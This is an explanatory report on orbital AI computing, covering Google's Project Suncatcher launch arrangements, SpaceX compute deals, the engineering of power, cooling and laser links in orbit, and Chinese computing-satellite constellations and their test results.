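# China's orbital computing satellites and Google's Project Suncatcher

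## What were Google and SpaceX discussing in May 2026, and why compute in orbit?

Orbital computing means running AI models or other heavy calculations on processors aboard satellites. Chinese organisations have been launching satellites for this since May 2025, when the company ADA Space and the research institute Zhejiang Lab put up a first group of 12, and they plan far larger installations for the 2030s. In November 2025, Google announced Project Suncatcher, a research project that aims to fly clusters of solar-powered satellites carrying its own AI chips, called tensor processing units (TPUs). SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, also wants to put data centres in orbit.

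In May 2026 Google said it was discussing Suncatcher launches with SpaceX. The talks concerned which rockets would carry Google's satellites, though some coverage presented them as part of a race between the United States and China.

### The launch talks and what came of them

The Wall Street Journal first reported on 12 May 2026 that Google was negotiating a launch deal with SpaceX, citing people familiar with the matter. One of them said Google was also talking to other launch companies. The Greek newspaper To Vima also carried the report. Google confirmed the talks the same day. *Google in Talks With SpaceX, Others About Future Launches for Project Suncatcher* (McLaughlin, 2026) quotes a Google spokesperson: "We have been in discussions with SpaceX and others regarding future Suncatcher launches." Google disclosed no prices or other details, and SpaceX did not answer reporters' questions.

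SpaceX was both the obvious carrier for Google's satellites and a competitor. Earlier that year it had applied to a US regulator for permission to launch up to a million satellites for its own orbital data centres. Google owned 6.1 per cent of SpaceX, though Bloomberg calculated that SpaceX's merger in February with xAI, Musk's AI company, had probably cut the stake to about 5 per cent. A Google executive, Don Harrison, sat on SpaceX's board. Buying launches from a rival is not unusual in this industry. SpaceX leads the commercial launch market, and Musk wrote on 6 May that it carries competitors' satellites "with fair terms and pricing". Some newcomers would rather not depend on SpaceX. Baiju Bhatt, a co-founder of the brokerage Robinhood, has raised 275 million dollars for Cowboy Space Corporation, which plans orbital data centres and its own rockets to launch them. According to Quartz,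 he expects launch capacity to stay scarce for several years.

The talks also became public a month before SpaceX's initial public offering. *Google in talks with SpaceX for Suncatcher orbital data center project* (Babu and Singh, 2026) described orbital data centres as one of the main reasons for the offering, since they would take a great deal of capital to build. Trading began on 12 June, and SpaceX (2026) reported gross proceeds of about $85.7 billion. An order from Google would have helped persuade investors that someone other than Musk wanted computers in orbit. This is an inference from the timing, which does not establish that the offering prompted the talks.

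Suncatcher's first hardware went up on a SpaceX rocket. Rojas (2026) reports in *Google tests AI chips in orbit with Project Suncatcher satellite* that a Falcon 9 launched from Vandenberg Space Force Base on 1 October 2026 with a prototype that Google had built with the Earth-imaging company Planet Labs and that carried four TPUs. The flight was a rideshare, on which many customers' satellites share one rocket, so Google needed only a small part of its capacity. It is unclear whether the booking came out of the May talks.

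On 19 November 2026, Google gave the larger order to Blue Origin, Jeff Bezos's rocket company. *We're partnering with Blue Origin on our first heavy-lift Project Suncatcher launch* (Beals, 2026) presents this as the project's first launch on a heavy-lift rocket, the class that can carry tens of tonnes to low orbit. The rocket is Blue Origin's New Glenn. *Google picks Bezos' Blue Origin to launch AI computing satellites in 2029* (Reuters, 2026) gives the target date as the first quarter of 2029 and the cargo as several satellites, each with about as much computing capacity as one rack of servers in an ordinary data centre. The date could slip, since New Glenn has already had delays and a launchpad explosion in May 2026. As of early December 2026, no comparable Suncatcher contract with SpaceX has become public, though Google could still treat this launch as the first of several and choose other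 companies for the rest.

### The June contract for computing on the ground

The launch talks are separate from a much bigger agreement that the same two companies signed on 5 June 2026. That agreement lets Google rent about 110,000 Nvidia GPUs (the graphics processors that run much of the world's AI), along with other processors and memory, for 920 million dollars a month until June 2029. Reuters' *SpaceX lands Google AI compute deal after Anthropic pact ahead of IPO* (2026) reports these terms from SpaceX's regulatory filing.

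All of this equipment is on the ground. Fortune (2026) describes it as spare capacity in SpaceX's Colossus complex, the data centres that xAI developed in and around Memphis, Tennessee. But crypto.news noted that SpaceX did not specify which data centre Google would use. Google called the deal "bridge capacity" to meet demand for Gemini Enterprise, its platform for AI agents.

Google is to pay SpaceX 920 million dollars a month "from October 2026 through June 2029", with a reduced fee while capacity builds up through September, according to the filing reproduced in Tesla North's *SpaceX Signs Massive $920 Million Monthly Cloud Deal With Google For AI* (2026). The Straits Times' *SpaceX inks $38.7 billion computing power deal with Google* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg story, instead gives a start date of October 2025, eight months before the two companies signed. Bloomberg's own version,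 published as Bloomberg Law's *SpaceX Inks $30 Billion Computing Power Deal With Google* (2026), has "from October this year", so an editor probably introduced the mistake when replacing those words with a date. Both versions give a total of about 30 billion dollars, which matches the 30.4 billion that 33 monthly payments from October 2026 would come to. Starting a year earlier would bring the total to 41.4 billion.

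Google will pay the full 30 billion dollars only if the contract runs its full course, as the financial newsletter capefearadvisors (2026) points out in *SpaceX, Adding It Up*. After 31 December 2026, either party may end the agreement with 90 days' notice. If Google gave notice on the first possible day, it would have paid the full fee for about six months, or roughly 5.5 billion dollars. So far the relationship looks more likely to grow. Musk wrote on 28 November that Google "has expressed interest in renting more compute from us", but gave no details, and Popa (2026), in *Musk says Google wants more SpaceX computing power*, could not confirm that the companies were negotiating.

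Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, made a similar deal with SpaceX in May, also to rent machines on the ground, for 1.25 billion dollars a month. Alongside the contract, Anthropic expressed interest in developing several gigawatts of orbital capacity with SpaceX, but this does not commit either company to build anything. Computing on the ground is currently a much larger business than computing in orbit. By Bloomberg's estimate, the chips that Google rents from SpaceX may draw well over 100 megawatts, while Google has only four chips in orbit.

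### Sunlight, heat and links between satellites

The main attraction of orbit is electricity. Data centres on the ground need land, cooling and a connection to a power grid, and AI developers have been running short of grid capacity. A satellite generates its own power. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told Fox News in November 2025 that in "a decade or so" people would regard orbit as a more normal place for data centres. Many engineers doubt it, and the experts Reuters cites say commercial use is years away because of launch costs, technical obstacles and the limited supply of satellites.

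The Chinese and American projects use or plan to use low Earth orbit, which extends up to about 2,000 kilometres above the ground. A satellite a few hundred kilometres up circles the planet in about 90 minutes. On many such orbits, it spends about a third of that time in the Earth's shadow and must run on batteries. A dawn-dusk orbit instead passes close to both poles and follows the line between day and night, so the satellite is almost always in sunlight, apart from short eclipses during one part of the year.

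The line between day and night shifts by just under one degree a day as the Earth travels round the Sun, so the plane of the orbit must turn at the same rate to stay on it. If the orbit is tilted correctly, the extra pull of the Earth's bulge at the equator turns it at this rate without any fuel. Engineers call such an orbit sun-synchronous, and the dawn-dusk orbit is the one that follows the line between day and night. Google's 2029 satellites are to go into a sun-synchronous orbit, according to the Chinese technology outlet TMTPost's *谷歌选择蓝色起源“新格伦”火箭执行太空AI计算项目发射任务*.

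A solar panel in such an orbit can produce up to eight times as much energy as the same panel on Earth, according to Google research reported by McLaughlin. A rough calculation gives a similar figure. Sunlight delivers about 1,360 watts per square metre above the atmosphere, compared with some 1,000 at the ground around noon on a clear day. Night, cloud and low sun reduce a ground panel's average output over the year to perhaps 15 to 25 per cent of its noon output. If the average is 17 per cent, the orbital panel produces eight times as much (1.36 ÷ 0.17). If it is 25 per cent, as in a sunny desert, the orbital panel produces between five and six times as much. The comparison covers energy per panel and excludes the cost of building and launching the satellite.

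Chips turn almost all the electricity they use into heat. On the ground, air or water carries that heat away. In the vacuum of space, a satellite can shed heat continuously only by radiating it, so pipes carry the heat to radiators, large panels that emit it as infrared light. A hotter radiator works much better, because the power each square metre emits rises with the fourth power of its absolute temperature, but the chips limit how hot the system can run.

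A satellite in low orbit stays in view of any one ground station for around ten minutes per pass. To work as a network, satellites therefore pass data to each other. Most designs use laser links, narrow beams of light that carry far more data than ordinary radio. The beam has to hit a small receiver on another moving spacecraft, and a high data rate gets harder to maintain as the distance grows.

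How fast those links must be depends on whether the satellites are used for inference or training. Inference means running a finished AI model, for example to answer a question or find a ship in a photograph. A small group of chips can handle one request without exchanging data with the rest, so satellites doing inference can work fairly independently. Training, which produces the model, takes far more computation. Thousands of chips may work on the same model at once, adjusting its internal numbers in small steps and exchanging results after each step. If the links are slow, the chips sit idle waiting for those results. Satellites that do inference well may therefore be useless for training.

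Computing satellites are satellites whose main payload is processors for AI or other heavy computation. Developers usually advertise their speed in TOPS, or trillions of operations per second. One POPS is a thousand TOPS. These are peak figures that real programs seldom reach, and they depend on the number format. A chip can typically do about twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on more precise 16-bit ones, so two satellites with the same rating may differ by a factor of two in what they can do if those ratings use different number formats. Adding up the ratings of a dozen satellites also assumes that they can all work on one problem together, which depends on the links between them.

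### Processing satellite data and serving users on Earth

People use the phrase "AI in space" for two different activities. One is on-board processing, the analysis of data on the satellite that collected it or on a satellite nearby. For example, a satellite might photograph a stretch of ocean to look for ships. Without a capable computer, it must store the images, wait until it passes a ground station, and send down as much as the radio link can carry in those few minutes. With an AI model on board, it can discard the cloudy frames, find the ships, and transmit a short list of their positions. The user gets an answer sooner, and the satellite sends much less data. The amount of computing can be modest because its value comes from being close to the camera.

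An orbital data centre processes data sent up from Earth and sends the results back down. The customer gains nothing from the computer being in space, so the satellites have to compete with data centres on the ground on price and reliability. Sunlight is free, but launch, cooling and replacement add costs. The satellites also need scale. A few chips can be very useful aboard an imaging satellite, but a commercial data centre may hold a hundred thousand.

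The same hardware can do some of both kinds of computing, and both face problems such as radiation damage and heat. A project may also start with satellite images, with the aim of later taking on work from customers on the ground. The two uses differ in where the data comes from and what the computing has to compete with. By that test, Suncatcher's goal is an orbital data centre, although its prototype is only a trial of the chips. A satellite that sorts its own photographs is good evidence that on-board processing works, but much weaker evidence that anyone could run a data centre in orbit at a price customers on Earth would pay.

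## What computing satellites has China put in orbit since May 2025?

China's two largest launches of computing satellites so far put 12 into orbit in May 2025 and eight in October 2026. ADA Space, a commercial company based in Chengdu, built all 20. Satellites in the first group have run AI models on images and astronomical data and have sent instructions to robots on the ground. One satellite in the second group has trained a model in orbit for about 45 minutes. The developers have announced the main results of these tests, but few of the details outsiders would need to check them.

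### The first 12 satellites

A Long March 2D rocket launched the first group from Jiuquan in north-west China on 14 May 2025. ADA Space built the satellites and Zhejiang Lab developed their core payloads, according to Tianjiang Shuo's *World's First Space Computing Constellation Successfully Launched* (2025). 克雷西 (2025), in the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI, reports that the satellites also carried ADA Space's own AI payloads alongside the lab's on-board computers and models, and that they had several investors.

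ADA Space says it developed and launched the 12 satellites itself, in a May 2026 listing document published by HKEX, the operator of the Hong Kong stock exchange. OODA Loop's *China launches first of 2,800 satellites for AI space computing constellation*, which carries a SpaceNews report, names ADA Space and Zhejiang Lab as the project's leaders. One trade report credited the satellites to the China Aerospace Science and Industry Corporation (CASIC), a large state-owned company, but the developers' own statements do not support this. CASIC is easily confused with the China Aerospace Science and Technology Corporation (CASC), the state company that makes the Long March rockets and announced the successful launch. Taibo Network's *The "Libra 10" satellite made its debut* (2025) attributes ADA Space's programme to CASC, apparently because ADA Space's Chinese name was mistranslated.

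The satellites fly about 500 kilometres up and carry AI processors, cameras for observing the Earth, and laser links rated at up to 100 gigabits per second. Together they can store 30 terabytes of data. The largest AI models on board have 8 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. These models are small compared with the leading ones on the ground, but large enough to recognise images well.

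The published computing speeds seem to contradict each other. Yicai's *China Launches Satellite Group to Boost Space Computing Power, Xinhua Reports* gives 744 TOPS for each satellite and 5 POPS for the whole group, but 12 satellites at 744 TOPS would total 8.9 POPS. Chinese reports explain most of the discrepancy. In Qingdao News' *全球首个太空计算星座升空* (2025), 744 TOPS is the speed of the fastest satellite. A total of 5 POPS then implies an average of about 417 TOPS, so some of the others must be much slower. Without a figure for each satellite, we can't tell how the rest of the capacity is divided.

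The number format is also unclear. The launch announcements gave the total in operations, which for AI chips often means calculations on 8-bit whole numbers, while a later report on Hangzhou's city website restated it as floating-point operations. Either way, the capacity is modest. unwire.hk (2025) equates 744 TOPS with 21 of Apple's A17 Pro, the iPhone 15 Pro's chip. By that measure, the 12 satellites together have the computing capacity of roughly 140 of these phones.

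### Why Zhejiang Lab wants to process images in orbit

An imaging satellite without a capable computer has to send its raw data down during short passes over ground stations. The stations forward the data to a processing centre, where computers correct the images and analysts or software search them for what the customer wants. The centre then sends out the results. He and Sheng (2025) reported in the Zhejiang Daily that contact lasts less than ten minutes per orbit and that less than a tenth of the useful data reaches the ground. Wang Jian, the director of Zhejiang Lab, told reporters that a Chinese satellite that observes the Sun produces 500 gigabytes of data a day but can return only 20, or 4 per cent.

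The lab expects the problem to grow. Li Chao, a chief engineer on the project, estimates in EHangzhou's *Space-AI computing solutions paving way for faster smart tech development* that one imaging satellite can generate about 0.1 petabyte (100 terabytes) of data a day. He expects more than 3,000 such satellites by 2032, which would together produce some 300 petabytes a day. He estimates that processing all of it on the ground would take around 100,000 servers.

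The radio link is the bottleneck. Even with ten minutes of contact on each of its 15 or so daily orbits, a satellite would need to transmit at almost 90 gigabits per second to return 100 terabytes a day, far faster than the radios on imaging satellites can usually transmit. More ground stations would add contact time, but a satellite over the open ocean would still have to wait until it came within range of one.

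However, Li's figure of 0.1 petabytes a day is probably near the top of the range. It is 200 times the daily output in Wang's example, and one satellite producing that much would fill the combined 30 terabytes of storage on the 12 computing satellites in about seven hours. If most imaging satellites produce less, the total of 300 petabytes would be proportionally lower. There is a case for on-board processing even at Wang's lower figure, because the satellite in that example still loses 96 per cent of its data.

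A computing satellite's processor first corrects the raw image for distortions and matches it to a map. A trained model then searches the image for a particular thing, such as wildfire smoke. If it finds smoke, the satellite sends down the location, perhaps with a small piece of the image as evidence. It can delete the other images or keep them for a later pass. A satellite that is busy or lacks the right model can send the data by laser to a neighbouring satellite, which may also reach a ground station sooner. Engineers can upload new models, so the same satellite might look for fires in summer and estimate crop yields in autumn.

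If the on-board model fails to detect a fire and the satellite then deletes the image, nobody on the ground can correct the mistake. On-board processing therefore suits tasks where speed matters and the target is well defined. It suits scientific archives less well, because researchers may later want to search the raw data for things nobody was looking for when the satellite recorded it.

### Nine months of trials with the first group

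Testing started slowly because the engineers faced the same short contact times. A month after the launch, they were still testing the satellites one at a time. He and Sheng describe researchers waiting at ten at night beside a ground station about five metres high outside the lab in Hangzhou. The dish started turning when a satellite came into view and stopped less than ten minutes later, and the team could run its tests only during that time.

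By early 2026, after nearly nine months, Zhejiang Lab had ten AI models running in orbit, according to the lab's account in EHangzhou's *China demonstrates AI computing power in outer space with satellite network breakthrough*. Two of them had 8 billion parameters each, one for images of the Earth and the other for astronomical signals that change over time. China Daily's *Chinese aerospace leaders engage industrial thrust* (2026) also describes a much smaller weather model, Fuxi, with 150 million parameters. The lab later raised the number of models to 20.

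In November 2025 the image model surveyed 189 square kilometres of north-west China and identified stadiums and bridges under heavy snow, which makes the task harder by hiding the edges and colours that a model relies on. The survey shows that a model of this size can analyse real images in orbit. But the lab's account doesn't include how many structures the model missed or wrongly identified, so its accuracy is unclear. The area was also small, equivalent to a square less than 14 kilometres on a side, so the survey doesn't show how the model would cope with the flow of images from a working satellite.

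The astronomical test concerned gamma-ray bursts, which are brief and extremely energetic flashes from distant galaxies. According to the lab, two satellites with X-ray detectors ran a model that classified the bursts with 99 per cent accuracy, though SpaceNews mentioned only one satellite with such a detector at the time of the launch. On-board processing is particularly useful here because many bursts last only seconds, and a quick alert helps other telescopes turn towards the source while it is still visible. The accuracy figure is hard to judge without the number and mix of signals. If 99 out of 100 signals were background noise, a model that labelled everything as noise would also score 99 per cent.

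The networking results are the weakest. The developers had presented the satellites as the first computing constellation with links all the way round its orbit, but after nine months the lab had established laser links among only six of the 12. The account gives no data rate for those links. Until all 12 satellites are linked, the 5 POPS total is just the sum of separate computers' ratings.

### A language model in orbit and two robots on the ground

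ADA Space has also used the same satellites to show that they can serve users on Earth. In November 2025, the company announced that it had deployed Qwen3, a general-purpose language model from Alibaba, on its satellites (Deng, 2026, *China launches eight new satellites to advance space-based AI computing network*, in the state-run newspaper Global Times). The deployment was for inference rather than training.

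In Chinese coverage, *Chinese aerospace firm unveils massive space computing plan* (Zheng, 2026) describes Qwen3 as the first general-purpose large language model successfully deployed in orbit. But the milestones in ADA Space's HKEX listing document date the first such run to October 2024, on a satellite the company had launched a month earlier. The company describes that run as a technical verification, so the later claim may refer to regular use. It is hard to tell how demanding the Qwen3 deployment was, because the model comes in sizes from under 1 billion to 235 billion parameters, and Deng's article does not specify which size was used or how quickly it answered.

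In the next demonstration, in March 2026, ADA Space and Shanghai Jiao Tong University used satellites to direct two robots, one humanoid and one four-legged. China in Space's *AI Constellation Successfully Tasks Robots on Earth From Orbit* (2026) describes the set-up, drawing on Chinese press reports. A person spoke a command to OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent. The system sent the command to the satellites, where a model worked out what the robots should do. The satellites then transmitted the decision to the robots, which the researchers had fitted with stronger antennas to pick up the signal.

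The news site IT Home first reported the trial on 16 March, citing a brief in the financial newspaper STAR Market Daily. Two days later, the state news agency Xinhua said the trial validated "the feasibility of space computing for powering silicon-based intelligent agents". The published description does not give the delay between command and movement, the number of attempts or the failure rate. The delay is especially important because a robot can take a few seconds to respond to a command to walk to a door, but one that is losing its balance needs an answer within milliseconds and must compute it on board.

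ADA Space argues that such a system would help robots where ground networks are missing or have failed. Robots there do need a connection, but an ordinary communications satellite could also link them to a data centre on the ground. Computing in orbit avoids the link between the satellite and the data centre, but uses a much smaller computer. All 12 satellites also currently follow a single orbit, so most places on Earth have none of them in view for much of the day.

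In April 2026 ADA Space announced that its system for controlling agents on the ground from orbit had passed 19 technical tests. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under the industry ministry, ran the tests, which makes them better evidence than a company's own demonstration. But Deng's report does not list the tests or the scores needed to pass, so readers cannot tell whether the tests measured something difficult, such as reliability over weeks, or only checked that each function worked.

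### The October 2026 launch

The second group went up on 14 October 2026 on a Zhuque-2E rocket from LandSpace, a Chinese commercial launch company. It shared the rocket with two experimental laser-communication satellites from another firm. ADA Space had signed the launch contract in March. Deng calls the eight satellites the first batch of the second group, which suggests that more will follow. However, Zhitong Finance's *国星宇航(06935)公布星算计划02组AI智算星座的第三方在轨测试情况* (2026), a summary of ADA Space's stock exchange announcement, treats the eight as the complete group.

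ADA Space planned four main experiments:

- training an AI model in orbit
- running a liquid-cooling system of the 10-kilowatt class
- unfolding large radiator panels to shed the heat
- exchanging data between satellites over fast laser links.

The first three are related because training keeps the chips working hard for a long time, and the satellite has to shed heat throughout.

Training also needs far more memory than inference. To run a model, the processor needs its parameters and some working space. In each step of training, the model makes predictions on a batch of data, and the computer measures the error. It then works backwards through the model to find how much each parameter contributed to the error, and adjusts them all slightly. To do this, it must also store the proposed changes and running averages of earlier ones. Common training methods use about 16 bytes per parameter,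 compared with two or fewer for inference. A 32-billion-parameter model therefore needs at least 500 gigabytes to train, but about 64 gigabytes or less to run.

Engineers can avoid much of this burden by adjusting only a small share of the parameters. Jiemian News' *中国信通院发布国星宇航“星算”计划最新测试数据* (2026) reports that earlier AI work in space was mostly inference or this lighter kind of tuning. Full-parameter training, which adjusts all the parameters, is a harder test of the hardware.

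### Results from the Libra satellite

CAICT released its first results in late November 2026, about six weeks after the launch. They mainly cover one satellite, Libra, which is rated at 32 petaflops (32,000 trillion floating-point operations per second) in the 8-bit FP8 format. The version ADA Space had presented in October 2025 was rated at more than 10 POPS, about a third of the rating of the satellite it launched a year later. Libra completed training and inference tests with Qwen3-32B, Alibaba's 32-billion-parameter model. It also trained a model continuously for 45 minutes and 33 seconds within one orbit. *Proyecto chino “Cómputo Estelar” completa pruebas de entrenamiento de modelos de IA* (Deng and Li, 2026) reports that the loss fell steadily during the run and that the satellite completed every step of the training cycle in orbit.

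This is the most substantial Chinese result so far, since it shows that a satellite can update all of a model's parameters while powering and cooling its own chips. It is not entirely clear which model the 45-minute run used, because ADA Space's English release, ACN Newswire's *CAICT Tests Confirm Adaspace's In-Orbit Training World Record* (2026), lists that run separately from the work with Qwen3-32B and does not name its model. The release also gives no loss values and does not identify the training data. A falling loss shows that the updates worked, but it does not alone show that the model became better at anything useful.

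At its full rated speed, Libra could perform about 87 billion billion operations in the 45 and a half minutes that the run lasted. Training takes about six operations per parameter for every token, the word fragment a language model processes as one unit, so this would be roughly enough to train a 32-billion-parameter model on 450 million tokens. Alibaba trained the Qwen3 models on about 36 trillion tokens, or 80,000 times as many. Libra would need almost seven years to match that at full speed, and real training seldom reaches even half of a chip's rated speed. A satellite like this could adapt an existing model to new data, such as images it has just taken, but training a large model from scratch would take many such satellites with very fast links between them.

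The first results omit laser links (the fourth planned experiment) and Libra's actual computing speed. The 32 petaflops figure is a nominal rating, although Jiemian presents the tests as a way to distinguish "paper" computing power from what is usable in orbit. According to the company's release, CAICT found the technical approach only "initially feasible".

In its release, ADA Space compares Libra's 45-minute run with Google's prototype satellite, which the company says ran its chips for around 15 minutes at a time. Deng and Li attribute that limit to heat. The comparison is therefore mostly about cooling, since a longer run does not necessarily involve more computation or a better-trained model. Libra's liquid-cooling loop and radiators worked normally, and ADA Space says they can support a 10-kilowatt computer continuously. The run is encouraging evidence for that, but it lasted only about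 half an orbit. Months of operation would better test the pumps, seals and chips.

The company also says the two groups now have nearly 50 POPS in total, which it calls the largest computing constellation in orbit. Libra accounts for about two-thirds of that. If the first 12 satellites contribute 5 POPS, the other seven new ones must contribute around 13 together. The total combines Libra's FP8 rating with older figures in an unspecified format. Nothing published yet shows all 20 satellites working on one task.

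### The third group and smaller launches

ADA Space also planned to launch a third group before the end of 2026. It asked launch companies for a rocket that could take 14 satellites with a total mass of 3,000 kilograms, or a little over 200 kilograms each, to a sun-synchronous orbit at 525 kilometres in the fourth quarter. No report of the launch had appeared by early December, and the total of nearly 50 POPS that the company announced on 25 November covers only the first two groups.

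In January 2026, a failed launch destroyed two of the company's experimental satellites, one of them a 3D-printed model for a customer. They were on a new rocket's first mission, which insurers generally will not cover. According to the listing document, the two satellites cost 8.4 million yuan, a small loss compared with losing a full group.

Other Chinese organisations have launched single satellites with AI on board:

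- The Chinese University of Hong Kong launched an Earth-observation satellite with a large AI model on 12 February 2026, as described by CUHK (2026).
- CAS Space, a company that grew out of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, launched the computing satellite S·AIDC-1 on 20 September, according to Yicai's *China’s CAS Space Sends AI Computing Power Satellite Into Space* (2026).
- North University of China-1 followed on 7 November. ChinaTechNews' *China Advances Orbital Intelligence with Dual Launches* (2026) describes how it filters images on board before sending them down. It is a trial for a planned network called the Taihang Constellation.

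Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications has gone further in opening its satellites to outside users. In August 2026 it announced regular service on a computing platform where researchers can submit a task, run their own software in orbit and get the results. Global Times' *World’s first space-based computing cloud enters routine on-orbit service* (2026) reports that more than 100 users had run hundreds of tasks. Most were experiments, such as trials of data storage and 6G communications, so they are a poor measure of demand from paying customers.

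### Two programmes that share their first satellites

ADA Space counts the 12 satellites launched in May 2025 as the first group of its Star Compute programme, and Zhejiang Lab counts them as the start of its Three-Body Computing Constellation. Many reports treat the two programmes as one project. For example, China in Space's *ADA Space Eyes Launching 2,800 AI Satellites* attributes the goal of 2,800 satellites to both organisations, but their targets are quite different. The October 2026 satellites belong to Star Compute.

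Star Compute would have 2,400 satellites for inference and 400 for training, orbiting 500 to 1,000 kilometres up. Some would follow the dawn-dusk line, and others would fly in other sun-synchronous orbits or closer to the equator. ADA Space wants about 1,000 in commercial operation before 2030 and all 2,800 before 2035. It intends them mainly for customers outside the space industry, such as operators of driverless vehicles, drones and robots. The company has moved away from collecting images itself. It gave up its surveying licence in February 2026 and now buys satellite images from other suppliers.

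Deng and Li give the final computing targets as hundreds of thousands of petaflops for inference and around a million for training, far more than is now in orbit. At the low end, 100,000 petaflops across 2,400 inference satellites would be about 42 each, not much more than the 32 of Libra, the most powerful one now flying. The inference target therefore depends mostly on building and launching many satellites like Libra. The 400 training satellites would have to average 2,500 petaflops, nearly 80 times as much as Libra.

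ADA Space says that the International Telecommunication Union, the United Nations agency that coordinates radio frequencies and orbits, has approved the orbits and spectrum for all 2,800 satellites. But China's national planning agency had approved only 60 additional satellites by May 2026, according to the listing document. The company's satellites are designed to last three to five years, so the first 12 will be due for replacement between 2028 and 2030, well before the full network is supposed to be ready.

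Zhejiang Lab's plan is smaller and closer to the original purpose of on-board processing. China Daily's *China launches space computing satellite constellation* (2025) quotes Wang's target of 1,000 POPS from a network of thousands of satellites. More recent statements put the network at just over 1,000 satellites. The lab wants about 100 in orbit by 2027 and about 1,000 by 2032. Li estimates that a network of that size could observe any point on Earth roughly every three minutes. He also expects each extra satellite to add less once coverage is good enough, which is one reason the lab concentrates on getting more out of the data.

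One English report gives the lab's target as 100 quintillion operations per second, 100 times the 1,000 POPS figure, probably because of a translation error. The Chinese expression 百亿亿, literally "a hundred hundred-million hundred-millions", equals one quintillion, and one quintillion operations per second is 1,000 POPS. With 1,000 satellites, each would need an average of 1 POPS, a little over twice the average in the first group. Libra's nominal rating is already 32 times the required average, so individual satellites are fast enough for the lab's target. The lab had linked six satellites by early 2026 and still has to build, launch and link about 1,000.

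## What larger orbital data centres does China plan?

ADA Space and Zhejiang Lab want to spread their computing over hundreds or thousands of fairly small satellites. The Beijing Astro-future Institute of Space Technology, which the city government backs, instead plans 16 very large data centres in orbit, each with about a gigawatt of electrical power, roughly that of a nuclear reactor. So far it has one test satellite, Chenguang-1, which produces at most six kilowatts.

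The state rocket maker CASC has proposed something on the same scale but has published almost no details. Two separate groups that both use the name Tiansuan already have small computers in orbit.

### The Beijing plan and its three phases

Beijing's science and technology commission presented the plan at a conference on 27 November 2025. The institute's director, Zhang Shancong, is also chief scientist of its company, Orbital Chenguang, which some English reports call Orbit Twilight or Orbit Dawn. The 16 centres would follow a dawn-dusk orbit 700 to 800 kilometres up, higher than ADA Space's first satellites. Their huge solar panels would increase drag, so the thinner air at that height is an advantage.

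Besides the data centres, the system would have relay satellites to carry data and a control network on the ground. The table combines the aims described in *Beijing institute plans to build space data centers* (Yang and Wang, 2025) with the computing targets in *Beijing Institute to Build China's First Space Computing Center* (Tang, 2025).

| Years | What the institute wants to demonstrate | Computing target |
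|---|---|---|
| 2025–2027 | Ways to power and cool computers in orbit, using several trial computing satellites and relay satellites | 1,000 petaflops within three years |
| 2028–2030 | Computing in orbit at a cost comparable to data centres on the ground, with a second group of satellites | 400,000 petaflops by 2030 |
| 2031–2035 | Mass production of satellites, and docking and assembly in orbit, leading to centres that can train and run advanced AI models | No figure in petaflops |

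The third phase depends on assembly in orbit because a gigawatt-class centre would be far too large for one rocket. Zhang says the centre would grow as modules dock with each other. Docking could also help with training, since chips in one structure can exchange data through short cables, which are easier to make fast than laser links between separate satellites.

The 2030 cost target is the hardest to judge because the institute has not published a cost estimate that outsiders could check. Some Chinese researchers also doubt that matching data centres on the ground is the right goal. *Seizing strategic high ground of space computing power* (2026), an article in the Chinese Academy of Sciences' bulletin, argues that replacing ground data centres is not the main value of computing in orbit.

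Chenguang-1 is rated at 25 petaoperations per second, so the target of 1,000 petaflops would take 40 satellites like it, and the target of 400,000 would take 16,000. That rating is for 4-bit operations, which chips typically do about four times as fast as 16-bit ones. If the targets refer to 16-bit operations, they would take around 160 and 64,000 satellites. Later satellites will presumably be more powerful, but the 2030 target would still require an enormous increase in computing capacity within a few years.

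Beijing added 22,000 petaflops of ground-based AI computing capacity in the first half of 2026, bringing its total to 82,000, according to Beijing Daily's *京研“算力上天”技术启动验证* (2026). At that rate, the city adds as much capacity as the institute's first-phase target about every eight days.

### Sixteen gigawatts, one gigawatt or "megawatt-scale"?

Published figures for the plan's power differ by a factor of thousands. Yang and Wang write that the orbit would supply an estimated 16 gigawatts to the network. *Beijing space lab targets orbital data centers for AI era* (Seibo, 2025) reports that the 16 centres together "could receive about 16 gigawatts of solar-generated power". Other reports, including Chen's for the trade publication DIGITIMES, describe a single gigawatt-class data centre. Xinhua's *Chinese tech firms race to build AI computing capabilities in space* mentions both a capacity of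 more than one gigawatt and a "megawatt-scale" centre by 2035.

One gigawatt is probably the approximate power of each data centre, and 16 gigawatts the total for all of them. China in Space's *Potential Space Data Centers Attracts Interest From State and Commercial Enterprises* describes the concept as 16 linked centres, each of gigawatt scale.

Both figures most likely refer to electrical power. "Solar-generated power" normally means electricity, although Seibo's word "receive" could suggest sunlight falling on the panels. The arithmetic also supports reading the figures as electricity. Good solar cells for spacecraft turn about 30 per cent of sunlight into electricity, so 16 gigawatts of sunlight would yield only 4.8 gigawatts, or 0.3 gigawatts for each centre. To generate 16 gigawatts of electricity, the panels would have to catch more than 50 gigawatts of sunlight. No published figure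 appears to measure the sunlight itself.

The "megawatt-scale" description is hard to reconcile with Xinhua's statement that the centre's computing capacity should exceed that of all China's current data centres on the ground, which Tang puts at about 400,000 petaflops. With Chenguang-1's ratio of computing to power, one megawatt would provide about 4,200 petaoperations per second, around 1 per cent of that total. Matching the total would take almost 100 megawatts, even if each 4-bit operation is counted as a full floating-point one.

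Xinhua may have written "megawatt" by mistake for "gigawatt". But engineers also use "megawatt-class" loosely for anything from one megawatt to several hundred. For example, Zhao Hongjie, quoted by the Chinese news site 环球网, expects a platform with 100,000 POPS to need power in the megawatt range. At Chenguang-1's efficiency, such a platform would need 24 megawatts. If Xinhua used the term this loosely, the centre planned for 2035 could be an intermediate step of perhaps a hundred megawatts or more.

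The gigawatt figure is therefore probably the eventual size of one centre, with no firm date. This fits Tang's account, in which Zhang expects the centre to "evolve into" a gigawatt-level one as modules are added. China in Space gives a more optimistic timeline, with the large centres deployed in the first half of the 2030s. One gigawatt is about 170,000 times Chenguang-1's peak power, and 16 gigawatts is about 2.7 million times.

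### What Chenguang-1 has done

The institute first expected to launch Chenguang-1 in late 2025 or early 2026. Hu and Song (2026) report in *China Launches Three Test Satellites for Space-Based AI Computing* that it launched on 24 July 2026 with four other satellites on a CAS Space Lijian-1 rocket. The satellite reached a dawn-dusk orbit more than 700 kilometres up, in the same band as the planned data centres. Space Launch Now (2026), a launch-tracking website, also lists it as Tianyi-48, a designation that the Chinese satellite maker Spacety uses.

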